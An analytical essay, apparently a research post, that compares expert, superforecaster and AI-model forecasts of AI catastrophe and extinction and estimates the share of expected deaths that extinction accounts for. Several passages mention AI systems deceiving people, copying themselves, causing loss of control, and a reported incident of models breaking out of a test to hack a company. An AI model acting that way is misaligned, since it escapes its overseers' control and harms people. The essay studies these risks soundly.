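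The direct questions are more useful for estimating the total risk of irreversible outcomes, because they include a takeover that kills nobody. That also makes them a poor basis for estimating deaths. If the median 5% were entirely extinction risk, expected deaths would be 400 million in a population of 8 billion. If only a fifth of it were, and disempowerment killed no one, expected deaths would be 80 million.

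Semafor's headline, *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, left out disempowerment, which made the result sound more exact than it was. The article also reported that nearly 58% of the researchers agreed AI could trigger catastrophic consequences. Those researchers had given extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, which is a more specific opinion than thinking that a catastrophe could happen.

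### Complaints about framing, funding and sampling

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the survey from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Dietterich thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk, and objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and later regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when.

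Dietterich is right about the general question, which states the assumption explicitly, but the three direct questions don't include it, and their medians were no lower. Van Erven's complaint is stronger. The loss-of-control question names a broad cause and the 100-year question sets a deadline, but a researcher could answer either without thinking of a particular chain of events. That matters for telling survivable disasters from extinction, because whether anyone survives depends heavily on how the disaster happens. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and the survey didn't require them to justify their predictions.

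Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should measure this. AI Impacts adds that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried about the risk. The survey refutes that claim even if its numbers are poor forecasts.

Scientific American reports that some researchers suspected the effective altruism movement of influencing the questions about existential risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has promoted the movement, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and the magazine also names Effective Altruism Funds as a backer of AI Impacts. Grace told the magazine that beliefs within AI Impacts vary more than people think, and pointed to an article Grace had written on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. The *FAQ* argues that funding for such work is easy to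 find, so there is little to gain by pleasing any one funder. It adds that much of the money went to respondents, who were typically paid $50 each, to get a less biased sample.

That is a decent answer to the charge that AI Impacts distorted the results, but it doesn't really answer the milder charge that people who worry about extinction tend to write surveys about it. Honest researchers could still write a survey with four questions that mention human extinction and none about the probability of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

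The evidence is better on whether worried researchers were more likely to respond. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts contacted took the survey. The invitation described its subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Just 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

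This makes it very unlikely that committed worriers produced the 5%. But it also means that people who could barely remember thinking about the question gave the same answer as the whole group, and 5% is a natural number to choose if you think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. AI Impacts rejects the related suggestion that "5%" often stands for something tiny. It argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. This is a fair reply if the suggestion is that people meant one in a million, but it is less persuasive if they meant 2%.

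Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told Scientific American that the survey left out AI ethics conferences, and that busy senior people were less likely to reply than junior ones. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes, but they have no comparable evidence about the ethics conferences. Adding four venues in 2023 made little difference to the results, but these were general AI conferences and a machine-learning journal, whose contributors had no obvious reason to think differently from researchers at the original venues.

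### What other surveys asked

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put a very similar question to researchers from two of the same conferences, also with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. Grace and colleagues report that the 524 respondents gave such outcomes a median probability of 2%. AI Impacts got 5% both three years earlier and three years later. Concern may have fallen temporarily, but small differences in wording or sampling seem a likelier cause, along with the round-number problem. Either way, a difference of a factor of two or so between surveys of this kind isn't good evidence that the danger has changed.

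A 2022 survey of researchers who publish on computational linguistics comes closest to the forecasters' idea of catastrophe. Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of 327 participants, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Superforecasters in the tournament thought that even a nuclear catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would very rarely cause extinction, so the least severe disaster that fits this wording is one most people would expect some of humanity to survive. But the wording has no upper limit, so the results don't separate respondents who had extinction in mind from those who expected survivors. "Plausible" is also not a probability, and researchers may disagree about whether a 1% chance is plausible. And since the statement is about decisions made by AI, it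 may not cover a person who uses a chatbot to build a weapon.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London took another approach in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. They asked, among other questions, "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted the thousands of replies by hand. The same team's article on the results, published by Responsible AI UK, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

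The two surveys measure different things, so their results are compatible. Someone can worry most about a harm that is already happening and still think extinction has a 5% chance. In the 2023 survey, more researchers expressed serious concern about false information than about any other scenario, yet the median researcher gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance. An open question avoids suggesting examples to respondents, but they may not mention all their worries, even ones they consider likely or severe.

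AI Impacts is a rival, but its criticism of the London survey's sampling seems fair on the main point. The London survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey, and its organizers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could favor this because they fear extinction, because they expect a terrible but survivable accident, or because they think society needs more time to adapt.

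## What do the forecasts of 2026 say at each level of severity?

Unlike AI Impacts' survey, three projects that published forecasts in 2026 asked about disasters well short of extinction. One group of experts gave a single type of AI risk a 21.5% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm within five years. Another group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, about 70 times lower. The two groups answered very different questions, which explains most of the gap, though probably not all of it.

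### Two panels and four AI models

The 0.3% comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave forecasts for two sizes of disaster. The smaller is an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The larger is a catastrophe as defined earlier, with AI as the direct cause.

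The 21.5% comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study of 272 experts that set its top threshold at a million deaths. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how everyone else answered and why, and then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030.

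The third project uses AI models instead of human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading models. The institute takes the eligible models that score highest on an index of general capability, one from each model family, and publishes the median of their forecasts. At the launch in September, the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web and submits new probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

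The table lists the main results in order of severity.

| What has to happen | Forecasters | By about 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts | 16% | 62% | |
| | LEAP superforecasters | 18% | 70% | |
| One type of AI risk causes over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | Delphi experts, for the highest-rated risk | 21.5% | | |
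| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| | AIRO's models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

Both experts and superforecasters thought that an AI-driven event of this size was more likely than not by 2050, while the public gave it 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event would come if it came at all. Both expert groups gave a 25% chance that this would be by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would be by 2035. Multiplying by the experts' 62% gives about 16% by 2031, the figure in the table, and 31% by 2035. (These are products of medians, so they are rough.)

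Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon.

This threshold is much lower for deaths than for damage, when both are measured in dollars. At the illustrative value used earlier, $10 million per death prevented, 50 deaths equal $500 million. An event that kills nobody has to do $100 billion in damage to qualify, which is 200 times as much. The 62% is therefore probably mostly a forecast of deadly accidents and attacks, including some that would kill fewer people than a single airliner crash.

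### A million deaths or $100 billion

In the Delphi study the inequality runs the other way, and money is much the easier route to the top level. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. Three of them are enough to show the problem:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
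|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most limited impact |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
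| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion and above | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The organizers told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could do several kinds of harm. A loss of $100 billion is therefore catastrophic even if nobody is hurt, though at $10 million per death it equals only 10,000 deaths. One of AIRO's thresholds for smaller disasters is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which works out at a lower rate of $2.2 million per death. At that rate, $100 billion equals about 45,000 deaths, still far short of a million.

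Ordinary economic change could produce losses on that scale. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes a panelist who called the question "severely flawed" for this reason. If 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 lose a year's work to AI, the damage is $10 million, well into the "substantial" level, even if everyone else benefits. If two million such workers lost a year's pay, the $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe.

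Cybercrime losses could also reach that level. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the figure for 2031 alone would be at least $93 billion if AI progresses rapidly. AI wouldn't cause all of those losses, but the Delphi question covers harm over five years and doesn't require it to come from a single event.

In a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now belongs to no level. They acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

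Experts gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, designing weapons, hacking and copying itself. They gave 21.0% to weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% to the concentration of power, and 16.6% to competition between developers. Of the 24 risks, 18 got at least 10%. For these estimates, the experts assumed that companies and governments take no new measures specific to AI. When they assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures instead, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

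The 24 probabilities shouldn't be added together, because the risks overlap and one disaster might set off another. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Forecasters weren't asked how likely it was that at least one of the risks would turn out catastrophic. A consistent forecaster's answer would be at least as high as their figure for the most likely single risk, but the survey responses don't show how much higher.

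The answers to this kind of question may also run high because of its format. Someone who knows little about a risk and spreads 100 points evenly over five levels gives the top one 20%, which is close to the highest results. The experts didn't simply spread their points evenly, since that would give an average severity of 3 out of 5 and the top risks scored about 3.5. But a rater who starts from an even spread and adjusts it will find it hard to get the top level down to 1%, let alone 0.1%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the extremes, and the published averages don't show this disagreement.

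In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, describes the result as at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Because any one of these outcomes would count, the published probabilities don't show how much of that 10% involves any deaths.

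### A tenth of humanity

LEAP defines its larger disaster by deaths alone, not financial losses. The experts' median forecast is 5% by 2100, less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The two groups are different people, though, so the drop may be only weak evidence of a change in the field's opinion.

The forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The institute described one world in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and another in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For the slow world, the experts gave an AI catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For the rapid world, they gave 1%, 5% and 10%. The forecast risk in the rapid world is therefore about twelve times as high by 2030, and five times as high by 2050 and 2100.

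Forecasters wrote that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of speed alone, since a world where AI advances that quickly might also have weak regulation or a fierce race between countries.

The institute then divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause, which avoids dividing one group median by another. The median share was about 30% in the slow world and 67% in the rapid one. Some experts gave AI a high share because they could hardly imagine a future catastrophe without AI involved. Others gave it a lower share because they thought the main dangers unrelated to AI were large in their own right. The share therefore depends partly on how people decide what caused a catastrophe. For example, a nuclear war that began because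 an AI system misread a radar signal could be counted as either an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one.

AIRO's models gave almost the same probability of an AI catastrophe as the experts for 2030, but three times the experts' probability for 2050 and two and a half times for 2100. They also put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 19%, against the experts' 10%. The models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of the four forecasts implies that the other two were each at least 4.5%, so only Opus 5 gave a figure as low as the human experts'.

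The four models come from two companies, have learned from much of the same text and can look up the same forecasts online, so their answers are closer to one or two independent opinions than to four. The best models now do about as well as superforecasters on the institute's own test, but that is little evidence of how well they can forecast something nobody will know the answer to for decades.

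AIRO's forecasts also give a higher probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is faster. If the best AI system in March 2027 is as strong as the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the probability rises by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

### Can 21.5% and 0.3% both be right?

One person could consistently hold both views. Suppose an expert thinks that by 2030 dangerous capabilities have a 15% chance of causing $100 billion in losses or a collapse of democracy with no more than a million deaths, a 5% chance of killing between one million and 800 million people, and a 0.3% chance of killing more than 800 million. This expert would put the chance of "catastrophic" harm at 20.3% on the Delphi scale, which counts all three outcomes, and the chance of a catastrophe from this source at 0.3% on LEAP's, which counts only the last.

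Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about the 2022 tournament, whose threshold of 800 million deaths was 800 times their one million. The gap is wider for financial losses. If each death is valued at $10 million, the smallest catastrophe in LEAP involves 80,000 times as much harm as the smallest financial loss that counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study.

The Delphi study is harder to reconcile with LEAP's forecast for its smaller disaster. Any single event that kills a million people or costs $100 billion also meets LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, so LEAP's probability should be higher. But LEAP's experts gave about 16% by 2031, while the Delphi experts gave 21.5% for only one of 24 risks.

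The Delphi and LEAP figures differ partly because they measure different things. The Delphi study counts gradual losses and damage to democracy, which a forecast of one event with deaths or dollar losses leaves out. The Delphi figure is also a mean, while LEAP's are medians. But the Delphi panel was probably more pessimistic too. Its members specialized in AI risk, some had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than other experts and less well calibrated than practiced forecasters. The 21.5% is better evidence that specialists expect very serious harm soon than that there is a one-in-five chance of a million people dying from it.

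### Who asked about extinction?

LEAP's ninth wave had no question about extinction, and the Delphi study's scale puts an existential threat to humanity in the same category as a million deaths, so neither can be used to update the 2022 tournament's estimate of how often an AI catastrophe would cause extinction. AIRO's main questions are about the death of a tenth of humanity and, separately, AI-enabled human disempowerment. It is the only one of the three projects to treat a loss of control that might kill nobody as a separate outcome.

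In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, by any route. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question for AI Impacts in 2023. The models' answers also varied much less. The middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures.

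Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models may be repeating an average of what people have written, including the results of the survey. This 10% is also not directly comparable with AIRO's 12.3% for a catastrophe by 2100, because Kauk's question has no time limit and includes disempowerment without deaths, and most of the models that answered it are not on AIRO's panel. The ratio of the two figures, about four in five, is therefore not an estimate of the share of AI catastrophes that would be irreversible.

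The numbers for extinction alone came from individuals. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that could improve themselves. The article presents the 10% as the risk "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger's post does not include.

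Hubinger's estimate does conflict with LEAP. If AI kills everyone within a decade, it almost certainly also kills a tenth of humanity within some five-year period, so Hubinger must give a catastrophe of that size by 2036 a probability above 10%. The median LEAP expert gave it 2% by 2050. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 0.8% for 2036, less than a twelfth of Hubinger's minimum. Different thresholds can't explain the gap, because Hubinger's outcome is more severe and has an earlier deadline.

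Other well-known warnings are harder to compare because they are vaguer about the outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of AIRO restated this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano gave no number, and although the headline refers to extinction, he warned primarily of a permanent loss of control, after which he wrote that "most people could die".

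Hubinger named an outcome and a deadline, which is about as much as any forecaster does. Some people still think such numbers shouldn't count as forecasts. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the objection that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling", and reports that 10% can also be a laboratory insider's shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. That may be true of casual remarks. The bigger problem is that people who post warnings are not a random sample of their colleagues. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected warnings from nine people, including staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but even a dozen such posts can't establish what the typical laboratory researcher believes.

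New information might explain part of the gap, because laboratory staff see new models before outsiders, and LEAP's survey closed a month before the summer incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But AIRO's models can search the news, and they made the forecasts above on September 10, the day after Hubinger's post. Their 6% by 2050 is still well below Hubinger's figure for 2036.

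The disagreement is about more than speed. Even for a world where AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median LEAP expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at just 5%. Some forecasters doubted that an AI disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments into protective rules. Hubinger and Christiano fear AI that improves itself rapidly, which might leave no time for smaller disasters to prompt such rules. The experts' own forecasts give this fear some support. They put the chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2035 at 31%, so a warning of that size probably won't come by then, which is most of the way through Hubinger's decade.

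Lesser incidents might serve as warnings if people agree on what they mean. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the Hugging Face break-in helped persuade Coxon to speak out. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, and that better security practices may be the more attainable first step.

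## How much of the expected death toll comes from extinction?

Neither LEAP nor the Delphi study produced a separate figure for extinction, so an estimate of its share of expected deaths has to start from the 2022 tournament. Based on the superforecasters' medians, extinction accounts for roughly half of the expected deaths from AI catastrophes this century. But that result depends on the average death toll of an AI catastrophe that humanity survives, which the organizers never asked forecasters to estimate.

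Suppose for now that we count only deaths and that the population stays at today's 8 billion. We then don't count people who would never be born because of an extinction.

### Expected deaths in each band

Hadshar reports that superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38%. In a population of 8 billion, that is about 30 million expected deaths. They put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 2.13%, which leaves 1.75% for a catastrophe with survivors. If such a catastrophe kills 20% of humanity on average, or 1.6 billion people, it adds 28 million expected deaths. Extinction then accounts for 52% of the total.

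The same arithmetic works for the other groups and for nuclear war:

| Forecasters and cause | Expected deaths from extinction | Expected deaths from survivable catastrophes (20% average toll) | Extinction's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 30 million | 28 million | 52% |
| AI experts, AI | 240 million | 144 million | 63% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, AI | 7 million | 28 million | 20% |
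| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 6 million | 63 million | 9% |

AI experts expect more than six times as many deaths as superforecasters do, but the two groups attribute a similar share of them to extinction. That share differs more between superforecasters in general and the 16 with the best reciprocal scores, who think extinction is much less likely.

Superforecasters judged AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but on these assumptions nuclear war has the higher expected death toll, at 69 million compared with 58 million for AI. Someone who trusts the superforecasters and cares only about the number of deaths therefore has no reason to rank AI first.

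All of these figures are rough because medians of different questions may not be consistent with each other, and means could give a very different answer. If one of the 88 superforecasters had given extinction a 50% chance instead of 0.38%, the group's mean would have risen by almost 0.6 percentage points, adding 45 million expected deaths.

### The average toll

The 20% is a guess, and the average could in principle be anything from 10% of humanity to nearly 100%. This is how extinction's part of expected deaths changes with it:

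| Average toll of a survivable catastrophe | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | Break-even toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 68% | 52% | 42% | 30% | 22% |
| AI experts, AI | 77% | 63% | 53% | 40% | 33% |
| Best reciprocal scores, AI | 34% | 20% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 16% | 9% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

The break-even toll is the share of humanity that a survivable catastrophe must kill, on average, for such catastrophes to contribute as many expected deaths as extinction. It equals the probability of extinction divided by the probability of a survivable catastrophe. For superforecasters, that is 0.38% ÷ 1.75%, or 22%. If the average toll is higher, survivable catastrophes account for most of the expected deaths.

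For the best reciprocal scorers and for nuclear war, the break-even toll is below 10%, and the average toll in this band can't be that low. On those forecasts, extinction therefore contributes less than half of expected deaths, whatever average one assumes. The superforecasters' and AI experts' forecasts don't show whether extinction contributes more or less than half. The superforecasters' break-even toll is so close to the assumed 20% that their figures support nothing more precise than "about half".

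The closest thing to a check on the 20% is a public forecast on Metaculus. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will cut the human population by 95% or more. With 309 forecasters, the estimated probability was 30%. A disaster that killed 95% of people would leave 400 million alive, so humanity could still survive it.

The superforecasters' medians imply that 30% of AI catastrophes kill at least 95% of humanity and that 18% kill everyone. That leaves 12% near the top of the survivable band. Even if all the milder catastrophes kill only 20% of humanity, the average death toll for the band rises to about 31%, and extinction's share of expected deaths falls to 41%. Extinction's share shrinks as more of the survivable disasters are near-total, because these kill almost as many people as extinction does, while the forecasters' probability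 of extinction stays the same.

The Metaculus figure is unstable. It stood at 68% when the question had 226 forecasters, but Metaculus has also listed it at 22%. The same calculation puts extinction's share of expected deaths at 25% with the first figure and 48% with the second.

### Tail exponents

Two bands are a crude way to describe a whole range of disasters. Statisticians often use a power law instead, in which the chance of a death toll D above x is

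P(D > x) = C × x^(−α).

C is a constant, and α is the tail exponent, which measures how fast probability falls as disasters get larger. When x grows tenfold, the probability falls by a factor of 10^α. Extinction kills ten times as many people as the smallest catastrophe, so between those two points α is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For superforecasters, α is log₁₀(2.13 ÷ 0.38), or 0.75.

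The largest disasters account for most expected deaths if the exponent is below 1, and small ones do if it is above 1. At exactly 1, disasters ten times as large are ten times as rare, so those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people contribute as many expected deaths as those that kill between 100 million and a billion. If the exponent is 0.5, disasters ten times as large are only about three times as rare, so each tenfold range contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it. If the exponent is 1.5, they are about 32 times as rare, and each range contributes about a third as many as the one below.

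The exponent also offers a way to replace the guess of 20%. If probability follows a power law all the way from a tenth of humanity to everyone, the shape of the curve fixes the average toll of the catastrophes in between:

| Forecasters and cause | Tail exponent | Implied average toll of a survivable catastrophe | Extinction's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 0.75 | 28% | 43% |
| AI experts, AI | 0.60 | 30% | 52% |
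| Best reciprocal scores, AI | 1.32 | 23% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 1.73 | 20% | 9% |

A figure of 20% suits nuclear war but looks low for AI, and the superforecasters' figure for extinction drops from just over half to 43%. An exponent below 1 means that the top tenfold range contributes more expected deaths than the range below it, but not necessarily that extinction contributes more than the rest of that top range. On this curve, extinction contributes more than half of the deaths above the 10% line only if the exponent is below about 0.64.

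The exponents for AI also fall as the horizon lengthens. Based on median forecasts, the superforecasters' exponent is 2.0 for 2030, 1.4 for 2050 and 0.75 for 2100, while the AI experts' is 1.2, 0.66 and 0.60. The superforecasters' exponent therefore crosses the dividing line between 2050 and 2100, and the AI experts' between 2030 and 2050. If we count only the years to 2050 and go back to a 20% average toll, extinction accounts for 18% of expected deaths for superforecasters and 59% for AI experts. A superforecaster and an AI expert who agree about 2100 can still disagree about which kind of disaster deserves more attention over the next 25 years.

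### From 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity

The tournament had no forecasts for disasters that kill fewer than 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey partly fills that gap. For 2050, its median expert gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 2% chance of a catastrophe.

From 50 deaths to 800 million is a factor of 16 million, or 7.2 powers of ten. Over that distance the probability falls by a factor of only 31, or 1.5 powers of ten. Dividing 1.5 by 7.2 gives a slope of about 0.2. (A chance of 62% allows for more than one such event by 2050. Converting both probabilities into expected numbers of events raises the slope slightly, to 0.23.)

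A slope of 0.2 is very flat, since each tenfold increase in the death toll cuts the probability by only a little more than a third. If the line between the two points were straight, the experts' forecasts would imply about an 8% chance of an AI event that kills at least a million people by 2050.

If that straight line holds, smaller disasters add little to the total. Events that kill between 50 people and 800 million would contribute about 4 million expected deaths by 2050, while catastrophes would contribute at least 16 million, since each kills at least 800 million people. This suggests that leaving out disasters below the 10% threshold did not seriously distort the earlier sums.

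The forecasts imply a 60% chance that the worst AI event by 2050 will fall between LEAP's two thresholds, but not how many people it would kill within that range. That 60% would add 30 expected deaths if every such event killed just over 50 people, and 480 million if every one killed just under 800 million. Narrowing that range would require asking forecasters about a threshold in between, such as a million deaths from AI by 2050.

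The lower threshold can also be met by either deaths or financial damage. If half of the 62% were for events that cost $100 billion but killed nobody, the chance of 50 deaths would be 31% and the slope would fall to about 0.17. Including events without deaths therefore makes the tail for deaths look steeper than it is, and correcting for this would strengthen the case that large disasters dominate the expected death toll.

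### Wars and epidemics

Forecasters' exponents are opinions. For wars and epidemics there are centuries of actual death tolls, and researchers have measured how fast the tail falls.

Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law fits well for wars above 7,061 battle deaths. The published exponent of 1.53 is for the chance of a war of exactly a given size. Subtracting 1 gives the tail exponent, about 0.53, which is for the chance of a war of at least that size.

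Clauset shows how odd such a distribution is by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimeters tall. Someone who measured a few hundred of them would get the average badly wrong. In the same way, a few decades without a great war are weak evidence that great wars have become less likely. In Clauset's model, any 100-year period has a 43% chance of including a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

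Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record of 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Their results correspond to a tail exponent of about 0.67, or 0.63 after scaling each war to today's population. They repeated the analysis 100,000 times with up to a tenth of the large conflicts missing, and the exponent stayed below 1 in over 99% of the runs.

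A power law with an exponent below 1 and no upper limit has an infinite average, which is impossible for deaths. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the world population lies at infinity, fitted the curve there, and converted the result back. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the average came to 37 million. The average of the recorded wars is 18 million, because the record doesn't include the worst wars that could happen. The deadliest recorded conflict relative to the population of its time, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed about 19% of humanity.

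Epidemics look similar. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) found an exponent of 0.71 for outbreaks from 1600 to 1945. They measured intensity as deaths per year as a share of world population, so a long, mild epidemic can rank below a short one that killed fewer people. Their exponent is therefore not directly comparable with those for AI catastrophes.

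Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) used total deaths from 72 epidemics, from 429 BC to COVID-19, and called the distribution "extremely fat-tailed". Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed the same data and disagreed. He found that a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the full set better than a power law. The power law does about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics. Its exponent was also unstable. It was 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths and kept growing as the cut-off rose, as a log-normal curve would predict.

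Corral is right that the power law is unproven, so the average death toll need not be infinite. But with the parameters Corral fitted, half of all expected deaths would still come from epidemics that kill more than 13 billion people, which is more than the world contains. Both curves need a limit at the world population, and under both, the rarest epidemics account for most of the expected deaths.

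The steepening Corral describes also appears in the AI forecasts. LEAP's experts give a slope of about 0.2 below the 10% line, and the AI experts of 2022 gave 0.66 above it for the same year, 2050. The comparison is loose because these were different panels four years apart, but it is a reason not to extend the 0.2 slope up to extinction. Doing so would imply that about 60% of AI catastrophes end in extinction, more than twice the share that any group in the tournament gave.

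The tail exponent also depends on how one counts events. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) compares whole wars with the separate attacks inside a single war. Across several studies it cites, whole wars have tail exponents of 0.5 to 0.7, while individual attacks have exponents of around 1.5, on the other side of the dividing line. AI disasters raise the same problem. If a flawed model causes fatal errors in 500 hospitals, counting them as one disaster will produce a fatter tail than counting them as 500 accidents.

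The experts' AI forecasts also look unusual compared with past disasters. If probability fell from LEAP's 62% chance of 50 deaths as it does for Clauset's wars, with an exponent of 0.53, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would be about 0.01%, some 200 times lower than the 2% the experts gave. This is only an illustration, because Clauset's exponent applies only above 7,061 deaths. The experts may be bad at estimating small probabilities. They may also believe that an AI catastrophe would come from something like an engineered virus or an AI that escapes human control, rather than from a larger version of an ordinary accident.

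### Recorded AI incidents

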